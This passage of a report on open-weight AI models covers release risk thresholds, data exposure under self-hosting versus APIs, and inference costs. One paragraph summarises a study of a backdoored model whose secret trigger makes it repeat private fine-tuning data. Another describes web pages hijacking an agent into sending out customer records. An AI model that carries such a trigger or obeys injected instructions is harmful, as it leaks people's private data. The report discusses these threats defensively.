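Such tests matter because of biological risk, which Wang gave as a reason for keeping the original Muse Spark closed. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, that model probably reached the "high risk" level in chemistry and biology before Meta applied safeguards. Meta then added several layers of protection and used the model in its Meta AI assistant. People who download Muse Spark Open can run it without external filters. The open version may lack some of the original's dangerous knowledge, or Meta may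 have revised its risk estimate after further testing.

Meta also changed the name of its safety framework between the releases. It assessed the original model under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* still used that framework, but the October announcement refers to the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Readers will need the full report to learn whether the release thresholds changed too.

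Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* describes how the company identifies, assesses and manages severe risks from its most advanced models. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) applied it to Nova 2.0 Lite, one of Amazon's closed reasoning models, and tested for dangers including offensive hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Those results cannot show whether Ergo is safe to publish, because Ergo is a different model and Amazon cannot withdraw it once it is published. Evidence comparable to OpenAI's would have to include tests of how dangerous an attacker could make Ergo by fine-tuning it.

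### How capable an open model can safely be

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI could publish a model fairly close to its best that was still below its High threshold. It had first treated a model as High in biology that July, with ChatGPT Agent, and none of its models had reached High in cybersecurity. In September 2026, it found that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which the 2025 edition of the framework defined partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model somewhat weaker than Astra could still be High, so being slightly less capable than the best models is no longer enough to meet the standard OpenAI applied to gpt-oss.

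Other developers may publish such a model anyway. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. If that gap holds, somebody could release weights with Astra's hacking ability around the spring of 2027. But the estimate describes a trend, and a developer could hold a dangerous model back, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. Defenders can use the closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good open ones.

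Attackers already use weaker open models. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to AI models, so keeping weights private had not stopped all of them. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. These findings do not implicate any of the three American releases, and Ergo was not yet out.

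The report does expose a gap in how OpenAI tested gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues measured the hardest tasks an attacker could accomplish with the model. A cheap model that cannot do anything new can still increase the number of ordinary attacks, and a test of peak ability would not detect that risk.

A developer that wants to compete with Chinese open models now faces a harder choice than OpenAI did in 2025. It can refuse to publish any model that an attacker could fine-tune to the High level, but its open model may then be much weaker than the best Chinese one, which customers can download for free. Or it can match the open models already available and argue that the marginal risk is small, in which case the least cautious developer sets the limit for everyone. Wallace and colleagues expected in 2025 that even small open models might eventually reach High. They called for training methods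 that make a model resist harmful fine-tuning, and for more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

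## Does running a model locally reduce data exposure?

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers sends no prompts to a model provider, so no provider can train on them, store them, lose them in a breach or hand them to a court. But the company has to protect the prompts itself, and may do so less well than the provider would. Running the model locally reduces exposure a lot compared with using an ordinary API account, but much less compared with using a closed model under the strictest contracts, which many companies could sign without buying any hardware.

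### Context exhaust

Context exhaust consists of the prompts and documents a company leaves with a model provider, its staff's corrections to wrong answers, and records of who asked what and when. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the idea prominent in July 2026. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) reports his argument that companies pay money for AI and also hand over knowledge to make the model useful. Nadella thought corrections were especially valuable. If a bank's loan officer tells a model that the bank ignores bonuses when it assesses income, the correction reveals a lending rule, even if it mentions no customer.

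Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, had made a similar complaint earlier that month. Nolan points out that both men had a commercial interest in such warnings. Microsoft sells the private cloud environments that Nadella recommended, and Palantir sells software that it says lets companies use any model without exposing what makes them competitive. Nolan adds that the warnings may push companies towards open-weight models.

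Amazon appeals to the same worry when it promises customers control. It wrote that customers could customise Ergo with their own data. A bank that does this on its own hardware keeps its corrections and can use them to improve its copy of the model. A bank that uses Ergo on Bedrock still sends its prompts to Amazon.

Nadella's argument is weakest on training. OpenAI says it doesn't train on business customers' data by default, so his warning applies mainly to companies that agree to training, as users of Meta's discounted "contributor" model do, and to employees who paste work into personal accounts. But a promise not to train on prompts doesn't prevent a provider from storing them, disclosing them to a court or losing them in a breach. It also doesn't cover metadata, the information a provider collects about each request, such as its sender, time and length.

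### Following one prompt

Suppose a bank customer complains about being refused a loan, and an employee asks a model to draft a reply. The employee pastes the customer's name, account number and last six months of payments into the prompt.

If the bank uses OpenAI's API, encryption protects the prompt in transit, but OpenAI's servers then decrypt it because the model can work only on readable text. Automated checks look for abuse, and authorised staff may read flagged requests. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says that the company removes API prompts and answers from its logs after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them. If the bank sends 2,000 such prompts a day, a thief who copied the logs could get 60,000 of them. Some API functions also store conversations so that software can resume them, for a time that depends on the customer's settings.

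If the bank uses gpt-oss through a hosting company, the host can read the prompt but OpenAI cannot. How long the host keeps the text depends on its contract. According to Amazon's documentation in 2025, Bedrock did not store prompts or answers by default and did not share them with the models' developers. Other hosts may promise less. Some customers also use a gateway, a service that forwards each request to one of several hosts and can usually read it too.

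Moving the servers to another country may not keep the prompt from American authorities, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law, lets them demand data that a US provider controls even if it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that the company would never give American authorities French data without France's agreement. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, called the data centre's location the least important factor in a company's sovereignty, according to Heise's *Microsoft CEO Nadella*. He was talking about competitiveness, but his point is partly right for legal access too, which depends heavily on who controls the servers.

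If the bank runs gpt-oss itself, the prompt travels from the employee's computer to a server in the bank's data centre and back. The bank's administrators can read it, and the bank decides when to delete it. The customer's record was already in the bank's database, so the bank has made another copy but hasn't given it to anyone new. A court can still demand that copy, but it would have to ask the bank, which would then know about the demand and could contest it. A provider can also contest an order, but the bank doesn't control how hard the provider tries.

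| | Developer's API | Third-party hosting | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the prompt | The bank; the developer's systems and authorised staff | The bank; the host's systems and authorised staff; any gateway | The bank's administrators and anyone else it lets in |
| Training on the prompt | OpenAI: not by default for business customers | Depends on the host's contract | Only if the bank does it |
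| How long the text is kept | OpenAI: up to 30 days in ordinary logs; no logging with zero retention; longer if the law requires | Depends on the host's contract | As long as the bank chooses or its regulators require |
| Which courts can demand it | Those with power over the developer or the bank | Those with power over the host or the bank | Those with power over the bank |
| What a breach could reveal | Stored prompts, possibly alongside other customers' | Stored prompts, possibly alongside other customers' | The bank's logs and any other system the attacker reaches from the server |
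| Who holds the metadata | The developer and its suppliers | The host, its suppliers and any gateway | The bank |

### What the courts made OpenAI keep and hand over

The best-documented case of legal access to AI logs is the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The court ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would have deleted, including those of some business customers. It later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of chats, but that order did not cover business customers.

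Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued the preservation order in May 2025. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* explains that, in her view, even data a company normally keeps only briefly can be important evidence once a lawsuit has begun, and it was too early to weigh that value against the burden of preserving it. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts. It also covered API customers, unless they had a zero-retention agreement, under which OpenAI never logs their prompts or answers. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu customers were exempt.

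A bank with an ordinary API account could therefore no longer rely on OpenAI's 30-day deletion. Willison called this a "massive competitive disadvantage" for OpenAI, because API customers could move to a provider whose retention promises no court had overridden. They could also have moved to an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, which OpenAI released while the order was still in force. But Altman had announced the model before the order, so the order cannot explain the decision to release it.

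OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to preserve the outputs of certain accounts and the older data, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI said in October that it kept these data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and that it was not giving the data to the Times or the court "at this time".

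The dispute over handing logs to the publishers lasted longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that the publishers' early requests included enterprise and API logs, but that the two sides later agreed to focus on consumer chats. The publishers asked for 120 million logs and OpenAI offered 20 million. After removing identifying details from most or all of the 20 million, OpenAI proposed running keyword searches instead of producing the whole sample, but Judge Wang ordered it to produce them all.

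The chats were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample excluded Enterprise, Edu, Business (formerly Team) and API customers. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. Judge Wang replied that the sample was a small fraction of OpenAI's tens of billions of consumer logs, which makes it roughly 0.1% or less. eWeek also lists the protections she relied on: OpenAI had removed identifying details, a protective order restricted use of the chats, and only lawyers could see them.

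District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). He found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has since complied.

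The sample ended about six months before the preservation order began, so OpenAI was handing over chats it had kept in the normal course of business, presumably because users had not deleted them. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. That criticism is harsh for a product whose users want to reread their old chats, but collecting less data is good advice for a bank, which needs the model's draft only for an afternoon and could delete the prompt the same day if its regulators allow that.

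Removing names would protect a bank customer less than it protects someone who asked ChatGPT for a recipe. Even after software deletes the customer's name and account number, six months of payments to an employer, a school and a village shop may still identify them.

A provider accused of deleting too much also has a reason to keep data that its customers want deleted. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding tools that could search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

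Courts can also seek particular conversations. *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (The News International, 2026) reports that a US federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep confidential the ChatGPT conversations linked to the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and ordered their release with most redactions removed. In a case like this, lawyers want the chats because of who the user is, so de-identification offers no protection.

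Even if the bank hosted the model itself, a court could still order it to produce the prompt and the draft reply if the customer sued over the refused loan, just as it could order the bank to produce emails. But the bank would no longer risk having its data retained because a newspaper sued another company.

### Breaches at providers and their suppliers

How much a breach reveals depends on what the company had stored. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. Customer records that a bank had sent to DeepSeek's service could have been exposed in full, but not records it had processed with R1 on its own servers.

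A less serious breach affected OpenAI's customers that November, when an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyse visits to its API website. OpenAI said the data included some API customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no prompts, answers, passwords or payment details. For a bank, the breach would have revealed which employees had OpenAI accounts. A criminal could have used that to write them a convincing fake email, but would not have learned anything about the refused loan. A zero-retention agreement would not have helped, because it covers prompts and answers, which Mixpanel did not hold.

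Metadata can reveal the subject of an encrypted conversation. Providers usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers recorded these patterns for 28 models and trained software to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from unrelated questions, which it did very accurately for most of the models. OpenAI, Microsoft and others responded by adding random padding to their answers. If an organization runs the model locally and the traffic never leaves its own network, an eavesdropper on the internet cannot observe these patterns.

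### What can go wrong on the company's own servers

Amazon makes anyone who downloads Ergo responsible for its security. According to Millward, Amazon says customers who host Ergo themselves must protect runtime data, meaning the prompts, answers and other material that pass through the model.

The simplest mistake is to leave the server open to the internet. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, accepts requests only from the same computer by default, but many people change this setting so that colleagues can connect. In September 2025, Cisco searched an index of internet-connected devices and found more than 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, about a fifth of which had models ready for anyone to use. *Silent Brothers* (2026), a longer and broader study by the security researchers SentinelLABS and Censys, reported about 175,000 exposed Ollama machines in 130 countries over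 293 days of scanning.

Both studies counted machines that strangers could reach, not data breaches. Many of the machines were on home connections. A stranger who reaches an Ollama server can use the model but doesn't automatically see earlier prompts. The danger grows when the model can use tools, an ability that nearly half the machines in the larger study advertised. If the bank connected such a server to its customer database, a stranger might be able to use the model to look up a customer.

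Flaws in the software that runs the model can even let an attacker take over the server. A large model needs several processors, and the programs that control them exchange messages. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that several widely used programs accepted these messages in a format that can carry commands as well as data, so an attacker who could reach the right connection could run commands on the server. Developers had copied the unsafe code from one project to another, and the affected programs included vLLM and SGLang, both of which can run Ergo. Developers have published fixes, but companies have to install them, and a provider with a security team will probably do so sooner than a firm with only one AI engineer.

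Model files can also be dangerous, because some older formats can contain program code that runs when someone loads the model. The security company Protect AI, which scans the files on Hugging Face, reported in April 2025 that it had checked 4.47 million versions of models and found unsafe or suspicious features in about 51,700 models. This figure includes files that merely looked odd, so far fewer were probably malicious. OpenAI distributes gpt-oss in a newer format, safetensors, which holds only numbers and descriptive information. A company that downloads the original files therefore faces little risk from this kind of tampering, but someone else's modified copy may come in an older format or with extra code.

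Running a model locally can also expose customer data to the bank's own staff. A bank normally lets employees see only the customer records they need. The model's logs can bypass that limit by collecting extracts from thousands of records in one file, which the engineers who maintain the model can read. The chat program may keep its own history, and backups may preserve both after the bank has deleted the originals. Logs kept by a provider such as OpenAI have the same weakness, but the provider's engineers are less likely to know the bank's customers.

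Fine-tuning creates a copy of the data that is much harder to delete. Models can memorise unusual text from their training data, such as account numbers. If the bank fine-tunes gpt-oss on old complaints, the weights may retain some customers' details, and the bank can't remove one customer's details by erasing a line. Heise reports Nadella's view that a company is sovereign if it can put its data and unwritten knowledge into the weights of its own models. The more of this information the weights contain, the more the company loses if someone steals them.

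In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested a more deliberate way of getting private data out of a fine-tuned model. They acted as a dishonest developer who prepares a model before publishing it so that, after someone else fine-tunes it on private data, a secret instruction makes it repeat the questions from that data. In realistic conditions, they recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 questions word for word. The attacker has to be able to send requests to the fine-tuned model, so a bank that lets only its staff use the model would be hard to attack this way. A bank that uses it in a public chatbot would need to trust whoever made the original weights, as with other hidden behaviour.

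### When a local model contacts the outside world

Everything so far assumes that the bank's model only reads and writes text. An agent may also search the web and call other services, and each search or call can send private information outside the bank.

The bank's agent might use a search engine to check whether the customer's employer has gone out of business. A careless query may include the customer's name and the word "loan" along with the employer's name. The search company would then have a record linking the customer to a loan, even though the model runs inside the bank's building. The search company's retention rules would apply to that record, and a court could demand it.

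The returned web page may also contain a hijacking attack like those in CAISI's tests, and the attack could make the agent send the customer's record to a stranger. Running the model locally does nothing to prevent this. The bank can reduce the risk by letting the agent contact only a short list of approved sites, or by using a separate agent without access to the record to search.

Passing difficult questions to a stronger cloud model exposes even more data, because the whole problem usually has to be sent. If the bank handles nine prompts in ten locally and sends the tenth to GPT-6, it discloses 90% fewer prompts, but it may not reduce the sensitive information it discloses by nearly as much. A disputed loan with a long history is harder for a small model than a routine change of address, and also more private.

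Customers who chose gpt-oss to keep data on their own systems are the least likely to send their harder work to OpenAI's paid models, because doing so would create the exposure they were trying to avoid. This weakens the case that gpt-oss leads users to those models.

Users can also switch from a local model to a hosted one without noticing. In September 2025 Ollama began to offer models that run on its own servers, through the same program that people use to run models locally. Their names end in "cloud", but an administrator who wants to be certain that data stays local has to block outgoing connections from the local server instead of relying on staff to read the label.

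### Keeping a closed model and exposing less

A company can get much of the same protection without open weights. The cheapest way is a zero-retention contract. The preservation order in the Times case exempted OpenAI customers who had one. The provider can still access each prompt while the model processes it, and the customer has to trust that nothing gets saved by mistake. OpenAI could presumably have started logging these customers' prompts, so another judge might not exempt them, particularly in a case about what a business customer did with the model.

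Cloud companies also sell access to closed models inside a customer's private cloud, a section of their data centres where the customer sets the network rules and access controls. A bank that already keeps its customer database with Microsoft or Amazon can use a model there too, so fewer companies see its prompts. A court could still order the cloud company to hand over data, or a thief could steal it, but the bank already faced those risks by storing its database there.

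Google supplies its closed Gemini models on servers in the customer's own building, including servers with no internet connection. This keeps the bank's prompt about as private as running gpt-oss would. It also weakens the argument that developers must publish weights to serve customers who cannot send data out, because a developer can deliver a locked copy to a ministry or a large bank and keep everyone else from downloading it. But such a system may be too expensive for smaller customers, and they can't inspect or freely modify the model as they could with open weights.

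Confidential computing is meant to let a company use someone else's server without trusting the people who run it. The processor encrypts the data in its memory and holds the keys, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled text. Before sending a prompt, the bank's software requests an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying the program it is running, and sends the prompt only if that program is the expected one. The same method can protect a developer's weights from the owner of the server. But encrypting the memory doesn't stop the approved program from exposing prompts, for example by writing them to a log, so somebody the bank trusts has to inspect the code.

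The hardware also has weaknesses. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They could then forge attestations, including ones for Nvidia's AI processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most criminals but not a dishonest data centre employee. Confidential computing therefore makes data much harder to steal, but customers still need a zero-retention contract.

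### Which arrangement exposes least

Self-hosting exposes the least data when the company has people to maintain the servers, the open model can do the whole job, and the server cannot reach the internet. A large bank can meet these conditions for drafting replies to complaints. It should still delete the logs quickly and keep customers' details out of fine-tuning data. If the work needs a stronger model, an isolated Gemini system or a closed model in the bank's existing private cloud probably exposes less data than a local model that repeatedly sends requests to a cloud model.

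For a firm of ten people with no security staff, a zero-retention contract with a well-run provider is probably safer than a server set up by an employee. Confidential computing, where the provider offers it, would add protection beyond the contract. The exception is a model that runs on one laptop with the network connection off and the disk encrypted. This setup needs little maintenance, and the smaller gpt-oss model can be used this way for text.

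Third-party hosting of an open model has no general privacy advantage over the developer's API. It reduces exposure if the host keeps no data and the developer would have kept logs for 30 days, or if the host is subject only to courts in the customer's country. A careless host or an intermediate gateway increases exposure. An ordinary API account with 30-day logs is adequate for text the customer would publish anyway, such as a product manual.

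In every arrangement, the bank can also send the model less data. Without the customer's name or account number, the model can still draft a letter explaining why the bank refused a loan, and an employee can add both afterwards.

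## Is running an open-weight model cheaper?

An open-weight model may be free to download, but the computers that run it cost money. Running one privately saves money mainly when the model is small or there is enough work to keep the hardware busy. A company with a few thousand requests a day will usually pay less by using the same model through a hosting company.

### How much memory a model needs

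Most models run on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once, and the weights have to fit in the GPUs' memory. The size of the weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. At 16 bits, a common format, gpt-oss-120b would take up about 234 gigabytes, nearly filling three 80-gigabyte GPUs.

OpenAI made the model smaller by quantisation, which means storing weights with fewer bits. The 114.7 billion expert parameters take up 60.9 gigabytes at 4.25 bits each, and the other 2.1 billion take up about 4.2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The total is 65 gigabytes, which matches the size of the file OpenAI published, so the model fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. The same calculation gives just under 14 gigabytes for gpt-oss-20b, so it runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

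The memory left over limits how many people can use the model at once. The GPU keeps a record of each conversation, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens. Based on the design in OpenAI's model card, the cache takes about 37 kilobytes per token for gpt-oss-120b if stored at 16 bits. A conversation of the maximum 131,072 tokens needs 4.8 gigabytes. The remaining 15 gigabytes on an 80-gigabyte GPU could hold about three such conversations, or nearly 50 of 8,000 tokens each, before allowing for other software.

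The larger models need much more memory. These estimates use one format for every parameter, so the real files are slightly larger than the last of the three sizes.

| Model | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4.25 bits | Example of hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 42 GB | 21 GB | 11 GB | A graphics card with 16 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 234 GB | 117 GB | 62 GB | One 80 GB GPU |
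| Muse Spark Open | 1,632 GB | 816 GB | 434 GB | Two Mac Studios with 512 GB each |
| Ergo | 2,200 GB | 1,100 GB | 584 GB | A server with eight H200 or B200 GPUs |

Meta's two Mac Studios have about 1,024 gigabytes of memory between them, so its demonstration must have used a quantised version of Muse Spark Open. Gupta writes in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that Ergo's smallest official file is 626 gigabytes. Eight 80-gigabyte GPUs could hold it with almost no room left for conversations, which is probably why the guides for running Ergo start with GPUs that have more memory. Gupta puts the price of such a server at $400,000 to $500,000.

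As with gpt-oss-120b, activating few parameters per token makes these models faster but doesn't reduce the memory they need. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters per token, or 42 gigabytes at 8 bits. Meta gives the Mac's memory speed as 1.2 terabytes per second, so two Macs working in parallel could read those parameters at most 57 times a second. If every token used all 816 billion parameters, the two Macs could produce only about three tokens a second for a single user.

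### What a million tokens costs

An API bill grows with the number of tokens, while the cost of a GPU grows with time, even when it is idle. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model for security teams, therefore calculates the cost of self-hosting as the number of GPUs times the hourly cost of each times the hours they run. Dividing the hardware's hourly cost by the millions of tokens it actually produces in an hour gives a cost per million tokens, which can be compared with an API price.

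In a hypothetical example, a GPU costs $2.50 an hour and can produce 7.2 million tokens in that time. A million tokens then cost about $0.35 at full use, $0.58 at 60% use and $3.47 at 10% use.

Few companies can keep a GPU fully busy. The GPU has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, but it can use a single read for many conversations at once. With only one conversation, most of its computing power sits idle.

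In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured how the request rate affects the cost of running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on an H100 GPU costing $6.98 an hour. Each request had 512 tokens of input and 256 of output. A million output tokens cost $7.60 at one request per second, $0.79 at 10 requests per second, and $0.31 at 100.

One request per second is 86,400 a day, more than many firms would ever send. The lowest cost is also of little use for a chatbot, because at 100 requests per second half of users waited more than 2.5 seconds for the first word. Patil found that keeping nearly all these waits below 0.3 seconds and delivering the rest of the text quickly raised the cost to $0.37. A well-tuned server could do better, because he had switched off some common ways of saving work, such as reusing the processed form of a repeated instruction.

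His results also suggest that active parameters affect cost more than total parameters once a server is busy. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, cost $0.21 per million output tokens at full load with 8-bit weights. The Llama model, which uses all 8 billion of its parameters, cost $0.24. The difference is small and comes from one pair of models, but it fits how mixture-of-experts models work.

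### The volume at which self-hosting pays

Somebody also has to install updates, fix faults and answer complaints when the model stops working. Suppose this takes about a fifth of an engineer's time, or $3,000 a month. Renting the hypothetical GPU for a 730-hour month costs $1,825, so the total is $4,825 a month.

The break-even volume is this fixed monthly cost divided by the API price per token. If running the model adds a cost for each token, such as electricity for an owned GPU, the divisor is the API price minus that cost. The table leaves out input tokens, which APIs also charge for, so it somewhat overstates the volume needed.

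| API price per million output tokens | Break-even volume per month | Share of the GPU's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| $0.60 (assumed price of a small open model at a host) | 8.0 billion tokens | 153% |
| $3 (Ergo on Bedrock) | 1.6 billion tokens | 31% |
| $15 (Claude Sonnet 5 on Bedrock) | 322 million tokens | 6% |

The Claude price is the standard rate in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list, in effect since September 2026. The comparison with Claude makes sense only if the open model on the company's GPU can do the same job. The same is true of the comparison with Ergo, because one such GPU could not run Ergo.

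At $0.60, one GPU could not save enough to cover both its rent and the engineer, even if it were fully used, but three could. At 60% use, the company would need about 45 GPUs, because each would save only $67 a month more than its rent.

A bank that drafts 2,000 replies a day, of 1,000 output tokens each, uses about 60 million tokens a month. The GPU could finish a day's drafts in 17 minutes. At the assumed host price, the bank would pay $36 a month for the same output, so it would be spending almost $4,800 a month to keep the customers' data on its own system. If the drafts can wait until morning, renting the GPU for an hour each night would reduce the rent to about $75 a month, but the bank would still need the engineer.

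### Why hosts can charge less

A hosting company combines requests from many customers, so its GPUs are idle less often. It can also spread a large model over many servers. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates that a server with eight H100s running DeepSeek-R1 can handle only about 16 users at a comfortable reading speed, at a cost of about $21 per million output tokens. On a cluster of 96 GPUs, the cost falls to $0.26.

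The weights take up most of a single server's memory and leave little for conversations. A cluster can put different experts on different GPUs, which frees memory for many more users. Even if a single-server owner accepts an uncomfortably slow 6 tokens per second for each of 100 users, the cost is still $9.41. Few companies have enough work for a cluster of 96 GPUs, so a host's advantage is very hard to match for the largest models.

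Ergo shows the same pattern. When the technical site ComputingForGeeks rented an eight-GPU H200 server to run it, the cost was about twice the Bedrock price, according to Gupta. Owning a server can also cost more than Bedrock. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the cost of a server with eight newer B300 GPUs at $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance, or about $23 an hour. To cost less than Bedrock, that server would have to process more than 9.2 million input tokens and 4.6 million output tokens every hour, assuming twice as much input as output.

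On 3 December 2026, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine offers of Ergo from seven companies, including Amazon. Most matched Amazon's standard Bedrock price, and the cheapest was 10% lower. The table below compares Ergo with closed models on a job that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million, as an agent working through long documents might.

| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
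|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | Closed | $0.035 | $0.14 | $0.49 |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | Closed | $0.06 | $0.24 | $0.84 |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | Closed | $0.30 | $2.50 | $5.50 |
| Ergo, cheapest host | Open | $0.90 | $2.70 | $11.70 |
| Ergo on Bedrock | Open | $1.00 | $3.00 | $13.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 on Bedrock | Closed | $3.00 | $15.00 | $45.00 |

For this job, Ergo costs much less than Claude Sonnet 5 but more than twice as much as Nova 2 Lite. Open-weight models aren't always cheaper than closed ones, because small closed models are also cheap to run. Discounts for repeated input can affect the cost more than the choice of host. Bedrock charges $0.03 per million input tokens for text Ergo has recently processed, so the job costs $4.27 instead of $13 if nine-tenths of the input is repeated.

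Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) estimates the cost of renting hardware to run gpt-oss-120b. A million output tokens cost $0.12 to $0.35 if the hardware is fully used, depending on the GPU, and $0.29 to $0.98 in a more realistic case. A host's prices must also cover staff and other costs. It could probably still undercut Nova 2 Lite's output price of $2.50, but would struggle to match Nova Lite's $0.24.

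The cheapest GPU for running gpt-oss in Ornn's estimate was the A100, which Nvidia announced in 2020. It cost $0.29 in the realistic case, compared with $0.64 for the newer H100. The two figures come from different software setups, so the gap is uncertain, but a company with old A100s may not need to replace them to run the model.

Hosts can also offer the same model on different terms. Ornn found that the most expensive host of a popular open model charged between 1.8 and 5.6 times as much for output as the cheapest. Some hosts quantise the weights more heavily or accept only shorter documents. One host of Ergo, for instance, limits a conversation to about a quarter of the length the model can handle.

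### The cost of a finished task

A model with a low price per token can be expensive to use if it needs many tokens. A task that takes 3 million tokens on a model priced at $1 per million costs $3, while the same task costs $2 on a model priced at $2 per million that needs only 1 million. Long chains of thought can make this difference larger.

Amazon reported that an attempt at a task in its private software-engineering test cost $1.41 on average with Ergo and $1.58 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, making Ergo about 11% cheaper. Ergo also passed more of the tasks, 65.4% against 58.6% for Kimi. Dividing the cost by the pass rate gives $2.16 per success for Ergo and $2.70 for Kimi, a saving of 20%. This assumes that users can spot failures for free and that another attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

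A closed model can be cheaper by the same calculation. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 passed 85.3% of Amazon's tasks, so its cost per success would match Ergo's if each attempt cost $1.84. In practice, an engineer has to check the work. If checking each attempt cost $10 (an invented figure), Opus 5.5 would be cheaper overall at any price below $4.88 per attempt, which is more than three times Ergo's cost. Cheap models are therefore most attractive for work that software can check automatically.

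Ornn compared 11 open-weight and eight closed models on a general index of ability. The cheapest open model that reached a given score typically cost about a fifth as much per task as a comparable closed model. But closed models were cheaper at some scores, and only closed models reached the highest scores.

### Why studies of break-even disagree

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar et al., 2025) calculates how long a company would take to recover the price of its hardware by running an open-weight model instead of paying for a closed one. Running gpt-oss-120b on two A100 GPUs costing $30,000 would take 3.9 months to pay off compared with Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and 30.9 months compared with GPT-5. The difference is large because Opus cost $75 per million output tokens, while GPT-5 cost $10.

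Pan and colleagues assumed that the hardware would run at full capacity throughout working hours, and they left out staff and maintenance costs. They also assumed twice as much output as input. A company that mostly summarises documents would have the opposite ratio, which would lengthen the time the hardware takes to pay for itself, compared with using GPT-5, from 31 months to about 54.

The more serious problem is that the comparison is with GPT-5, when a company that finds gpt-oss-120b good enough could buy it from a host instead. At a host's price of $0.60 per million tokens, the hardware would take about 40 years to pay for itself. That figure is unfair to self-hosting in one respect, because Pan and colleagues assumed that two A100s would produce only 220 tokens per second, and a company with enough simultaneous requests could get far more out of them. At the assumed rate, the cost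 of the hardware spread over three years is about $6 per million tokens, some 20 times Ornn's realistic estimate for an A100.

A long payback period is also risky because API prices tend to fall after a company has bought its hardware. Mozilla found that the lowest price for a model of roughly GPT-4's ability fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. If the price of matching GPT-5 fell at that rate, the $30,000 of hardware would save only about $11,000, however long the company kept it. But prices can also rise, as they did in August 2026, when DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level.

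Knoop and Holtmann (2026) were more optimistic in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*. They tested gpt-oss-20b and three other small models on ordinary graphics cards, the most powerful of which cost about $2,000. Electricity cost $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens, and the cards added $0.01 to $0.05. The hardware paid for itself in under four months, even compared with cheap APIs.

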